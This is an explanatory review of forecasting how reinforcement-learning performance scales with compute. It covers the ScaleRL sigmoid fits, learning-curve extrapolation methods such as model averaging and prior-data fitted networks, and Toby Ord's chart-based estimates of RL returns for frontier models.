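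They often traced these failures to answers that hit the length limit. An answer cut off before it reaches a result is wasted, which shrinks the effective batch. With 768 attempts per step, runs typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and their scores did not recover without intervention.

ScaleRL instead interrupts the model when its reasoning reaches a randomly chosen length between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, inserting a phrase that tells it time is up and it should give a final answer. In the standard runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of cut-off answers stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. In the larger-batch run it sometimes approached 7%, but enough complete answers remained in each batch to keep training stable. For Scout it stayed below 2%.

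Besides the problems caused by truncation, several runs with GSPO collapsed partway through, and Khatri and colleagues could not find out why. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not the larger Scout, so a loss function that is manageable in a small model can be unusable in a larger one.

The sigmoid can only rise, so if a run breaks down, its scores will fall below the forecast even if the curve fitted the earlier scores well. A forecaster therefore needs to watch other measures besides the pass rate. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of truncated answers, which can show signs of a breakdown before the scores do.

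They found that stable recipes follow predictable curves, but they identified many of those recipes by running them and seeing which ones remained stable. Someone with a new recipe can fit a good curve to the first few thousand GPU-hours without knowing whether the recipe will remain stable.

### How demanding the forecasts were

The 100,000 GPU-hour result sounds like a test over a huge range, but the forecast covered only one doubling of compute, and the model was already close to its ceiling when the forecast began. Khatri and colleagues do not calculate how much improvement was left to predict, but their published constants make it possible. For the main run, the fraction of the total gain at compute C is

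q = 1/(1 + (10,909/C)^1.70)

This gives 93.0% of the total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 97.7% at 100,000, which leaves only 4.7% for the second half. The total gain cannot exceed 64.5 points, because the starting pass rate cannot be negative, so the forecast rise over the second half was at most about three points. If the starting pass rate was 30%, the forecast rise was 1.6 points.

The same calculation for two other tests gives similar results.

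| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to | Gain made by end of fit | Gain made by end of check | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% | 3.1 points |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% | 5.7 points |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% | 4.3 points |

The Scout forecast was harder than the headline one because it covered nearly a threefold increase in compute and a larger remaining gain. In all three cases, though, predicting almost no change in the score would have been only a few points off.

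A forecast of continued growth would not have done much worse over such a short range. If the main run had followed a straight line in log compute from 50,000 GPU-hours on, with the sigmoid's slope at that point, it would have been at most 1.9 points above the sigmoid by 100,000 GPU-hours. That gap is less than the two-point margin of error, although forecasts from the two curves differ greatly at a million GPU-hours.

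The two-point margin is a harsh standard for this test because it measures differences between separate runs. Here Khatri and colleagues predicted the continuation of a single run from its earlier scores, and each new measurement had a sampling error of at most 0.4 points. Several measurements together could show a one-point departure from the prediction, and could also count against the power law with a ceiling of 100%. If we again assume a start at 30%, fitting such a law to the sigmoid's values up to 50,000 GPU-hours gives roughly 67% at 100,000, about three points more than the sigmoid.

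The main run is good evidence that performance levelled off and that a sigmoid fitted to most of the rise can locate the ceiling. It is weak evidence that a forecaster could have found the ceiling much earlier, because none of the sigmoid fits that Khatri and colleagues compare for this run stops before 50,000 GPU-hours. An accurate forecast from a fit that stopped at 11,000 GPU-hours would have been much stronger evidence, since it would have had to predict almost half of the total gain and extrapolate ninefold in compute.

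The other tests by Khatri and colleagues vary in strength. They repeated the exercise with longer answers, different batch sizes and a mixture of maths and programming problems, usually fitting the first half of the run, and report that the second half followed the forecast each time. The test with longer answers may have been the most informative, because that model improved slowly and had a halfway point of 11,272 GPU-hours. They give budgets of between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours for their larger runs. The forecast would have covered the rise from 63% to 86% of the total gain, or up to 15 points, if this run's budget was 30,000 GPU-hours, but less than three points if it was 100,000.

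In the mixed run, maths and programming followed separate sigmoids. The maths ceiling was 59.5%, within the margin of error of the 61% from training on maths alone. The programming curve had a similar ceiling, 61.5%, but a much lower B of 1.09, so it approached the ceiling more gradually. Even with the same model and recipe, a forecaster would have needed separate constants for the two subjects.

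These tests all support the sigmoid, and together they are more convincing than the longest run alone. But one group ran them all, training mainly on one set of maths problems and scoring on held-out problems of the same kind.

### Criticism and later tests

Interconnects calls the study the first definitive paper on scaling RL, but notes that it doesn't cover how the curve changes with the training data or how to choose the starting model. The post also questions how much the problem set can improve stronger models. The writer's team has often seen an 8-billion-parameter model learn to solve problems like these just by imitating worked solutions, so larger experiments may need harder ones.

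Interconnects also says that these curves have a different use from pretraining laws, which help developers choose the size and data of a run they cannot try out first. RL curves, in its view, are more useful for deciding which of several algorithms to continue with on an existing model. This reading is reasonable because a comparison can be right even if both ceilings are somewhat wrong. However, the post describes the curves as fitted to a quarter of the compute, which overstates the extrapolation. The share was half in the main run and a little over a third for Scout.

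*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same sigmoid to formal mathematics, where a program checks each step of a proof. The Stanford group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems and measured the share it had solved at least once so far. They counted compute in attempts and, like Khatri and colleagues, dropped the earliest data because it showed an unrepresentative burst of progress.

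Bailey and colleagues' fits changed little when they removed up to the last 30% of the data, and the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when they randomly dropped half the points. But removing the last 30% tests extrapolation to only about 1.4 times the fitted range, and dropping points from one run doesn't show how much a new run would differ. This matters when they compare results with and without a judge. In their method, the model also writes practice problems for itself, and the judge, a second copy of the model, assesses how useful they are. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. That gap exceeds their own margin but not the two-point margin that Khatri and colleagues adopted after repeating whole runs. Bailey and colleagues treat the fitted ceiling as an additional measure and rely mainly on the scores from long runs.

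Their results are another case where a fitted ceiling was a limit of the training method, not of the model. With the practice problems, the model passed the fitted ceiling of their best ordinary RL method in fewer than 80 rounds of training.

The ranking of the losses in ScaleRL did not hold for Bailey and colleagues. They chose CISPO as a baseline because of its ScaleRL results and tuned its learning rate, but it did worst of the three ordinary RL methods they tried. With CISPO, the model's answers quickly became too uniform, so it solved a theorem either on nearly every attempt or not at all. Their measure may have made this uniformity more harmful to the score, because it counts a theorem as solved after a single success, which rewards variety more than an average pass rate does. Their model had also had extensive RL on formal proofs before the experiment. Either difference could explain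 the reversal, and a developer in a new field would have to compare the losses again.

Studies also reached different conclusions about the number of attempts per problem, but their results are compatible. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts while keeping the total batch fixed. The ceilings were between 58.5% and 61%, with no clear trend, and they concluded that this choice is of secondary importance. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number rises with the compute budget, but they tested far larger numbers and, in their main comparison, let the total batch grow with the number of attempts. Khatri and colleagues had suggested that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches.

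Cheng and colleagues' comparison of the sigmoid with a straight line is an independent check on the equation, but not on the ScaleRL recipe. They used GRPO with ratio limits similar to DAPO's and trained for 350 steps, compared with 7,400 in the longest ScaleRL run. They also tested on established benchmarks instead of problems held out from the training set. The straight line forecast their maths run better, but the run may have been too short to level off, or the sigmoid may work less well for other tests than for held-out training problems. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

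## Forecasting with several candidate curves

When several curves fit the same run, a forecaster can keep them all, give each a weight, and check how much the forecast depends on the weights. This takes more work than extending the best-fitting curve, but it helps show how much error could come from choosing the wrong curve. Ordinary error bars omit this error, which dominates distant forecasts.

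### Three sources of error

Noise is the most familiar source. Two runs with the same recipe end at different scores because chance affects which attempts the model generates, and a finite test adds sampling error to each score. Measuring how much runs differ requires repeating them, as Khatri and colleagues did to get their two-point margin. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues trained additional copies of small Delphi models with different random seeds and used them to forecast the largest model's score on a maths test. Their forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average when they averaged scores over several seeds, and by 10.2 when they used only the original run at each compute budget.

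Parameter error remains even if the equation has the right form, because a few noisy measurements leave its constants uncertain. Form uncertainty is the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

The earlier example, with pass rates of 30%, 40% and 50% at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, shows how these errors grow with distance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes an extrapolated straight line as a weighted sum of the measurements, where each weight tells how far an error in that measurement shifts the forecast. For the line through the three points, the forecast at 1,000,000 units is

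−2.17 · R(1) + 0.33 · R(10) + 2.83 · R(100)

which gives 90%. If the last measurement is one point too high, the forecast is 2.8 points too high. At 1,000 units, the same mistake shifts it by only 1.3 points.

If each score comes from one attempt at each of 500 problems, its standard error s is about 2.2 points. With independent errors, the standard error of the line's forecast is

s · √(1/3 + (x − 1)²/2), where x = log₁₀ C

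This is 3.4 points at 1,000 units and 7.9 at 1,000,000. Zhao and Ren draw a similar band for pretraining loss, and the band widens with the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs. They state that it assumes a fixed floor and a power law. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty in the other constants.

An interval of this kind can be far too narrow. The line's 90% interval at 1,000,000 units runs from 77% to 103%. The sigmoid that rises from 20% to 60% also passes through all three points, but with its floor and ceiling held fixed, its interval runs from 59.1% to 60.0%. The two intervals don't overlap, even though the curves fit the data equally well.

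A bigger test doesn't help with this. With 50,000 problems at each of the three budgets, the line's interval narrows to 89–91%, but if the sigmoid is right, the forecaster is more confident in a wrong answer.

Forecasters often compute such intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many artificial datasets made by reshuffling or resampling the original. *M3* (2026), the report on a model of financial markets, uses 2,000 of these datasets to get intervals for a scaling law fitted to 20 training losses. One exponent is estimated at 0.379, with a 95% interval of 0.259 to 0.510, so a hundredfold increase in the corresponding input would reduce its part of the loss to between 10% and 30% of its previous size. According to the report, even this wide range depends on the assumed form and leaves out variation between runs, because each configuration was run only once.

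### A known form can still be badly fitted

Settling the form would not remove the other errors, as the best-known scaling law in pretraining shows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a law, named after their language model Chinchilla, that relates loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data and repeated the fit. According to the summary in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), they found that the published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow because the fitting software had stopped too early during the bootstrap. Some conclusions still held, including the advice on how to balance parameters and data.

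Software usually fits such a law by starting from thousands of guesses, improving each one step by step and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that this method can miss the best fit, and that it returns one answer even when very different constants fit almost equally well. On artificial data, they found two curves whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

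They then applied the standard procedure to four real sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. Again at 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed from these alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum.

These factors sound worse than the corresponding differences in loss, because on a flat curve a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the excess loss falls as C^(−0.1), 14 times as much compute lowers it by 23%. Delphi was one of the four sets, and its registered forecast was very accurate, so a successful forecast doesn't prove that the data had ruled out the alternatives.

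Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that cannot miss a good fit. They rewrite the law so that raising any constant raises every prediction within the range of the data. The search divides the space of possible constants into boxes, and the curves at a box's lowest and highest corners bound every curve inside it over that range. If no curve within those bounds could fit as well as one already found, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and checks the smaller boxes the same way. A variant finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal fits.

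For a law with three constants, each end of the range took less than a minute to compute, but an equally strict search for laws with five constants required too much computation. The power law with a ceiling has the same three-constant form when written for failures, 1 − R = (1 − A) + D/C^B, so the method would apply to it directly. The resulting range shows which forecasts are possible if we accept any fit within, say, 1% of the best. It is not a probability interval, and it does not account for noise between runs.

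### Weighting eleven curves at once

Researchers who tune neural networks began combining learning curves more than a decade ago, because they train hundreds of networks with different settings and want to stop the poor ones early. In 2014 three researchers in Freiburg recorded 800 learning curves of image classifiers and tried to predict each classifier's final accuracy from the first part of its curve.

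Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014), in *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, at first used Bayesian model averaging. This method gives each form a probability of being correct, updates the probabilities with the data and averages the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. It often put too much confidence in a single imperfect curve. The method assumes that one of the listed forms is true, so as data accumulate, nearly all the weight can go to whichever wrong form fits slightly better than the others.

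They therefore added the curves together instead, which allows shapes that no single form can produce. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, used eleven forms, including power laws and S-curves:

f(t) = w₁ · f₁(t) + … + w₁₁ · f₁₁(t)

Here t is training time, and the weights w₁ to w₁₁ must be positive. The method works as follows:

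1. Fit each form separately to the accuracy measured so far, to get starting values for its constants. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw many combinations of weights, constants and noise levels by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method that visits a combination more often the better it explains the data. Reject any combination whose curve ends lower than it began.
3. Extend the curve for each combination to the end of training. The spread of the end points is the forecast.
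4. Stop the run if the chance of beating the best network so far is below 5%.

Domhan and colleagues tested their early-stopping method on three standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Searching for good settings took roughly half as long as it did without early stopping, and the networks it found were about as good. In one experiment, the average time fell from 40 hours to 18. With a large network, they finished a search in about 8 days on four GPUs and estimated that it would have taken more than 20 days without early stopping.

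The forecasts were much less reliable than this success suggests. In the 2014 experiments, only about 30% of the final accuracies fell inside the 90% intervals. About 59% fell below them, because the assumed curves did not flatten as much as the real ones. The typical error was 25 percentage points after 10 passes through the training data and 11 points after 60. Domhan and colleagues accepted the overestimates because they do little harm in their application, where they only let a poor run continue for longer. An overestimate could do more harm in budgeting a large RL run, since it could lead someone to pay for gains that never come.

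### Networks trained on artificial curves

MCMC is slow, and its results depend on technical settings. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues replaced it with a neural network called LC-PFN in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023). They generated 10 million artificial learning curves by combining three forms with random weights and constants and adding noise. They then trained the network to predict a probability distribution for the rest of each curve from the part before a random cutoff. The trained network can forecast the rest of a real curve in one step, without fitting.

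LC-PFN took less than 0.1 seconds per forecast, while the best MCMC version took over 100 seconds. On artificial curves, LC-PFN also assigned slightly more probability to what happened. Adriaensen and colleagues tested it on 20,000 real curves from four collections covering tabular, image, text and protein data. When both methods used the same assumptions, LC-PFN was about as good as MCMC on one collection and better on the other three. It also made the search for a good model two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets.

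It failed to speed up the search on all three tasks in one of the collections, NAS-Bench-201. The curves there have an inflection point, where the slope stops rising and starts to fall, and Adriaensen and colleagues think it probably failed because these curves did not resemble any of the artificial ones. The older method with eleven forms gave the best forecasts there when only a small part of each curve was visible. A Bayesian forecast gives almost no probability to shapes missing from its starting assumptions, however fast the calculation is.

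Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built a successor, NSL-PFN, trained on a wider range of artificial curves, including some with up to three breaks and some that get worse for a while before improving again. On 72 curves from image classification, the typical forecast error fell from 6.4% or 5.0% with either of two forms alone to 3.8% with both, 3.2% with breaks added, and 2.8% when some curves could also get worse. On simpler language data, the additional shapes raised the error from 1.5% to 1.9%. Allowing for more shapes therefore improves forecasts of complicated curves but makes forecasts of simple ones less accurate.

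NSL-PFN's intervals also assume that a curve improving at the cutoff will usually have no further breaks. Lee and colleagues built this assumption into the artificial training curves because they reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, so training on such cases would make the forecasts too vague. This is sensible for typical curves, but the intervals then leave out the unexpected breaks that worry someone planning for 10,000 times the compute. The test curves also came from supervised training and pretraining, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to RL.

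### Choosing a form by its held-out error

Forecasters can also let past forecasts decide which forms to keep. They fit each form to the smaller-scale part of a curve, predict the rest and compare the errors. In 2022 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published a collection of scaling curves that has become a standard benchmark for this purpose. They also proposed a form that is useful here. For an error measure y, such as the failure rate, it can be written as

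(y − c)/(y₀ − y)^α = a · x^(−b)

where x is the scale, y₀ the starting error, c the limit, and a, b and α are constants. If α = 0, this is the power law with a ceiling. If α = 1, it is the sigmoid law, because the left side is then the remaining gain divided by the gain already made. A forecaster can thus fit α instead of choosing between the two.

Lee and colleagues compared this form with others on several collections of curves. The table gives the approximate typical percentage error on the held-out part of the curves.

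| Form | Image classification | Language tasks | Large language models | Curves that worsen and recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a limit | 10.5 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Power law with a limit | 8.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' form | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Broken power law | 4.1 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| NSL-PFN | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The form that allows a flat start did better than the plain power laws in every column. The broken law was the best single equation in three columns, but on the large language models it did worse than a power law without a limit, despite its flexibility.

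Held-out data are no longer a fair test once the forecaster has used them to choose a form. Caballero and colleagues use held-out data to choose the number of breaks, so they measure the final error on separate points that they did not use for that choice.

The held-out error can also set the width of the forecast interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that bootstrapping a forecast understates its uncertainty, because it measures how much the fitted curve varies but not how far a new result may lie from the curve. Its alternative is conformal prediction, in which the forecaster fits the curve below some cutoff, records the errors above that cutoff, and widens the new forecast's interval to match them. This requires the new case to resemble the test cases, so the errors must come from extrapolating in the same direction.

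That requirement limits what RL forecasters can do at present. Forecasters who have errors from earlier runs at twice the fitted compute can calibrate an interval for another doubling, but not for a thousandfold increase. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) has more data, from two public leaderboards. It builds 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of the intervals contain the actual score. Their width comes mostly from real variation between models, with little from error in the fit. No comparable collection of long RL runs is available.

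A single test gives a forecaster little basis for choosing between curves. Cheng and colleagues' two runs favoured different curves, so a forecaster with only those results would have good reason to keep both.

### Hints as additional measurements

Getting more information from the models already trained can also narrow the choice. If small models score near zero on a hard test, many curves fit equally well. In one case, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

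Their remedy is to make the same problems easier by degrees. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, hide a share of the words in a complete one, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows. They then fit one equation to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the strength of the hint, and σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are constants, including the upper limit A. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. When fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the formula predicted the maths score of the 10^23 FLOP model, 25.9%, to within three points. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from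 21 points to 4.3.

These forecasts are across models of different sizes. Applying the method to an RL run would require the further assumption that extra RL compute affects accuracy in much the same way as a stronger hint does. Even then, hints would mainly help to locate the start of the rise. When a stronger model guides the answers, that model sets the limit at which accuracy levels off, so the fitted ceiling is weak evidence of how far RL could improve the weaker model.

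### A weighted forecast from three measurements

The straight line and the three sigmoids with ceilings of 60%, 70% and 80%, which all pass exactly through the three measurements, allow a complete example. Each weight is the probability that the forecaster gives to that curve. The mixed forecast is the weighted average

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + w₄μ₄

where μ₁ to μ₄ are the individual forecasts. At 1,000 units, ten times the last measurement, these are 56.0%, 58.0%, 58.8% and 60.0%, with the line last. At 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the last measurement, they are 59.8%, 68.2%, 74.2% and 90.0%.

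All four curves fit the data exactly, so the data leave their weights unchanged. The table shows results for four sets of weights. The spread is the standard deviation of the individual forecasts around the mixed forecast, in percentage points.

| Weights (sigmoids to 60%, 70%, 80%; line) | Forecast at 1,000 | Spread | Forecast at 1,000,000 | Spread | Chance of exceeding 70% at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
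| 25%, 25%, 25%; 25% | 58.2% | 1.5 | 73.1% | 11.0 | 50% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%; 70% | 59.3% | 1.3 | 83.2% | 10.8 | 80% |
| 30%, 30%, 30%; 10% | 57.8% | 1.3 | 69.7% | 8.8 | 40% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%; 10% | 56.9% | 1.4 | 65.1% | 9.5 | 20% |

Changing the weights moves the near forecast by 2.4 points and the distant one by 18. A developer whose decision depends on exceeding 70% at 1,000,000 units would estimate a chance of success between 20% and 80%, depending entirely on opinions held before the run.

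The mixed forecast should also include the error within each curve. The total variance is

Σ w_k · σ_k² + Σ w_k · (μ_k − μ)²

where σ_k is the standard error of curve k's own forecast. The first sum covers noise and parameter error, and the second covers disagreement between the forms. With equal weights, 500 test problems and the sigmoids' floors and ceilings held fixed, the total standard deviation is 3.0 points at 1,000 units and 11.8 at 1,000,000. Disagreement between the forms accounts for about a quarter of the variance at the nearer distance and nearly nine tenths at the farther one. A larger test would therefore improve the near forecast a good deal and the distant one hardly at all. Differences between repeated runs would add to both totals, and three measurements from one run cannot show by how much.

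A later measurement can change the weights. Suppose the developer extends the run to 1,000 units and measures 57%. The developer then multiplies each curve's weight by how likely that result would be if the curve were right. With 500 test problems, weights that started equal become 31%, 31%, 24% and 14%, and the forecast at 1,000,000 units falls only from 73% to 70%. With 16,000 attempts, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the measurement practically rules out the line and the sigmoid that rises to 80%, and the forecast falls to about 64%. Precise testing is most useful at the largest budgets, where the curves' predictions have begun to differ.

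The result also depends on which curves are included. A sigmoid from 28% to 52% fits the three measurements exactly too, and it predicts 52% at 1,000,000 units. Including it with equal weight lowers the mixed forecast by 1.3 points at 1,000 units and by 4.2 points at 1,000,000. A curve with a later break could change the distant forecast by much more. The spread in the table reflects only the differences among these four curves, so it understates the true uncertainty.

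An average can also mislead. With equal weights, the forecast for 1,000,000 units is 73%, but the score will be near 60% if the sigmoid that levels off at 60% is right, and near 90% if the line is right. For distant forecasts, it is better to give each curve's result alongside the average. Forecasters should also fix their weights before they see what the curves predict, so that they cannot adjust the weights to get a result they like.

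### What a usable forecast reports

Readers can judge a forecast only if they know how the forecaster made it. It should state:

- the measure, including the test, its size and the number of attempts per problem, since these determine the sampling error and the shape of the curve
- the recipe that stays fixed, because the forecast applies only to runs that follow it
- the range of compute in the fit, its unit, and any early measurements left out
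- the distance extrapolated, as a multiple of the largest compute in the fit
- every form tried, including those rejected, with the forecast and weight for each
- the held-out error, the distance at which the forecaster measured it, and whether the same data helped to choose the form

In the example, a forecast with equal weights would give 58% at ten times the largest measured compute, with a 90% interval of roughly 53% to 63% before allowing for differences between runs. At 10,000 times, it would list all four results, which range from 60% to 90%, with a note that the measurements don't favour any of them. There would be little held-out evidence to report. A line through the first two points predicts the third exactly, but that is a single success at ten times the fitted compute. The sigmoids can't be tested this way, because each has four constants and there are only three measurements.

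## Estimates for frontier models from public charts

In October 2025, Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* estimated the return to RL compute for the strongest models from a few charts that OpenAI and xAI had shown at launches. It concluded that a gain like that between successive GPT generations would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. The estimate uses a handful of numbers, so readers can check each step.

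### From two charts to a factor of 10,000

OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition. The left-hand graph plots accuracy against RL compute, and the right-hand one plots it against inference compute, the computation the model uses to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed their numbers. Ord judged from the spacing that each axis covers a factor of 100. The November 2025 paper version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* shows that relative values in a later version of the chart confirm this.

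In the right-hand graph, 100 times the inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. In the left-hand graph, 100 times the RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord reasons that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, or 10,000 times as much.

The second chart, from the launch of o3 in April 2025, uses another version of AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute grows by three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the horizontal axis probably shows RL compute, not total training compute. The earliest o1 model on the chart was trained with 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

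If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain, ten times the RL compute should be worth about three times the inference compute (the square root of 10). OpenAI's charts of performance against answer length are consistent with this. With about ten times the RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. Ord found the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and science, and says it would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. This second comparison is weak support because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so Ord had to infer the increase from the gain it was supposed to explain.

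### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. To express such a step in RL compute, Ord goes through inference. Two studies suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the effect of 100 times more training. One is Jones's work on the board game Hex, and the other is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. The full chain is

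log₁₀ M = r · s

where M is the required multiple of RL compute, r is the number of orders of magnitude of RL that match one of inference, and s is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that match a GPT step. With r = 2 and s = 3, M is 10^6.

Ord rounded r to 2. The table gives values of r calculated from the endpoints of each chart, once with a straight line in the pass rate and once with a straight line in its log-odds. Both calculations keep s at 3 and the inference figure at 100 times the compute for a rise from 20% to 80%.

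| Chart and curve | Gain per tenfold increase in RL compute | Compute for 20% to 80% | Compute for a GPT step |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, straight line | 16.5 points | 4,300× | 280,000× |
| o1, log-odds | 0.69 | 11,000× | 1,200,000× |
| o3, straight line | 15.5 points | 7,400× | 640,000× |
| o3, log-odds | 0.76 | 4,500× | 300,000× |

If the pass rate follows an S-curve, as a straight line in log-odds implies, then fitting a straight line to the pass rate itself biases the estimates from the two charts in opposite directions. The o1 data cover only the steep middle of the S-curve, so the fitted line overestimates the slope below 33% and above 66%. The o3 data reach 88%, where the S-curve has begun to flatten, and averaging in this flatter part makes the line underestimate the slope in the middle.

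The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of four, which is small for this subject. The choice of functional form matters little here because the range from 20% to 80% lies mostly inside the data. Errors in reading the chart matter more. If the true endpoints of the o1 line were 35% and 64%, the straight line would give 14,000 times the compute for the rise from 20% to 80% and 1,600,000 times for a GPT step. If they were 31% and 68%, it would give 1,800 times and 73,000 times.

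The two exchange rates matter most because they are multiplied together in the exponent. If r were 1.5 and s were 2.5, a GPT step would take about 5,600 times the RL compute. If they were 2.5 and 3.5, it would take about 560 million times. If both rates are off by half an order of magnitude in the same direction, the answer therefore changes by two to three orders of magnitude. Ord calls the last step an educated guess, and the figure of 1,000,000 is best read as one too.

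### How well the premises hold

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objects that the o1 chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axes. The labelled version supplies the numbers, but it still has few data points, as does the o3 chart.

Both charts also measure a single skill. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any test other than AIME, and AIME can measure little further progress because o3 already scored near the maximum. From 88%, another tenfold increase in compute takes the straight line to 103.5% and the log-odds line to 94%. A GPT step, by contrast, improved models at almost everything. The chain assumes that an exchange rate from competition maths also holds for that broad improvement, and that it stays constant over six orders of magnitude.

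The exchange rate between RL and inference is defined only where either can produce the same gain. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that adding inference compute is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. For those tasks r is undefined, and a comparison on AIME leaves them out. Ord later suggested that inference returns may fall once a chain of reasoning outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), because the model then has to work from a summary of its earlier reasoning. That would shift the exchange rate in RL's favor.

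RL compute and inference compute are also hard to separate in the left-hand o1 graph. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as those of DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, part of the rise attributed to RL is a gain from inference. The return to RL at a fixed answer length would then be lower than Ord's figure. Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from the longer answers. In a comparison of two Anthropic models, one with reasoning training and one without, RL improved performance modestly at equal length. It also allowed the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, which improved performance much more.

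Changes in the training recipe are another possible source of error. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter post, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining doesn't explain the gains between them, but better algorithms or better problems to train on still could. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the jump from GPT-4o to o1 to a major algorithmic innovation that didn't require much more training compute. The o1 curve describes returns after that innovation, so forecasters can't use it to predict the effect of another one.

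Epoch AI's strongest point is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In a chart by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's curve would cut r from 2 to 1 and reduce the compute increase needed for a GPT step from 1,000,000 times to 1,000 times. The runs in Khatri and colleagues' chart used far less compute than o1 and o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the gap between two recipes can change with the compute budget. Still, OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when RL was a small part of its training costs, so later recipes have probably done better than o1's.

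### Does RL learn too little from each FLOP?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that the poor returns may come from how little information RL gives the model. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. It can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, the amount needed to pick a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Later in training, the next token is often easy to guess, and Ord estimates that the model then learns about 3 bits from it.

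In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. That is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about three million times less. The model can learn a full bit only when its success rate is 50%. At 88%, the result is more predictable and supplies about 0.53 bits.

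These are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and Ord lists several reasons to treat them with care. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, and a bit about whether the model completed its task is probably more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

A more basic problem is that a constant handicap cannot produce a lower slope. Suppose RL learns 10,000 times less from each FLOP than some other method whose score follows a + b · log₁₀ C. The score under RL is then

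a + b · log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b · log₁₀ C

The curve starts lower but gains the same b points from each tenfold increase. The slope decreases only if the information per FLOP keeps falling during training. Answers that grow longer can cause this, and if their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, the slope against compute halves.

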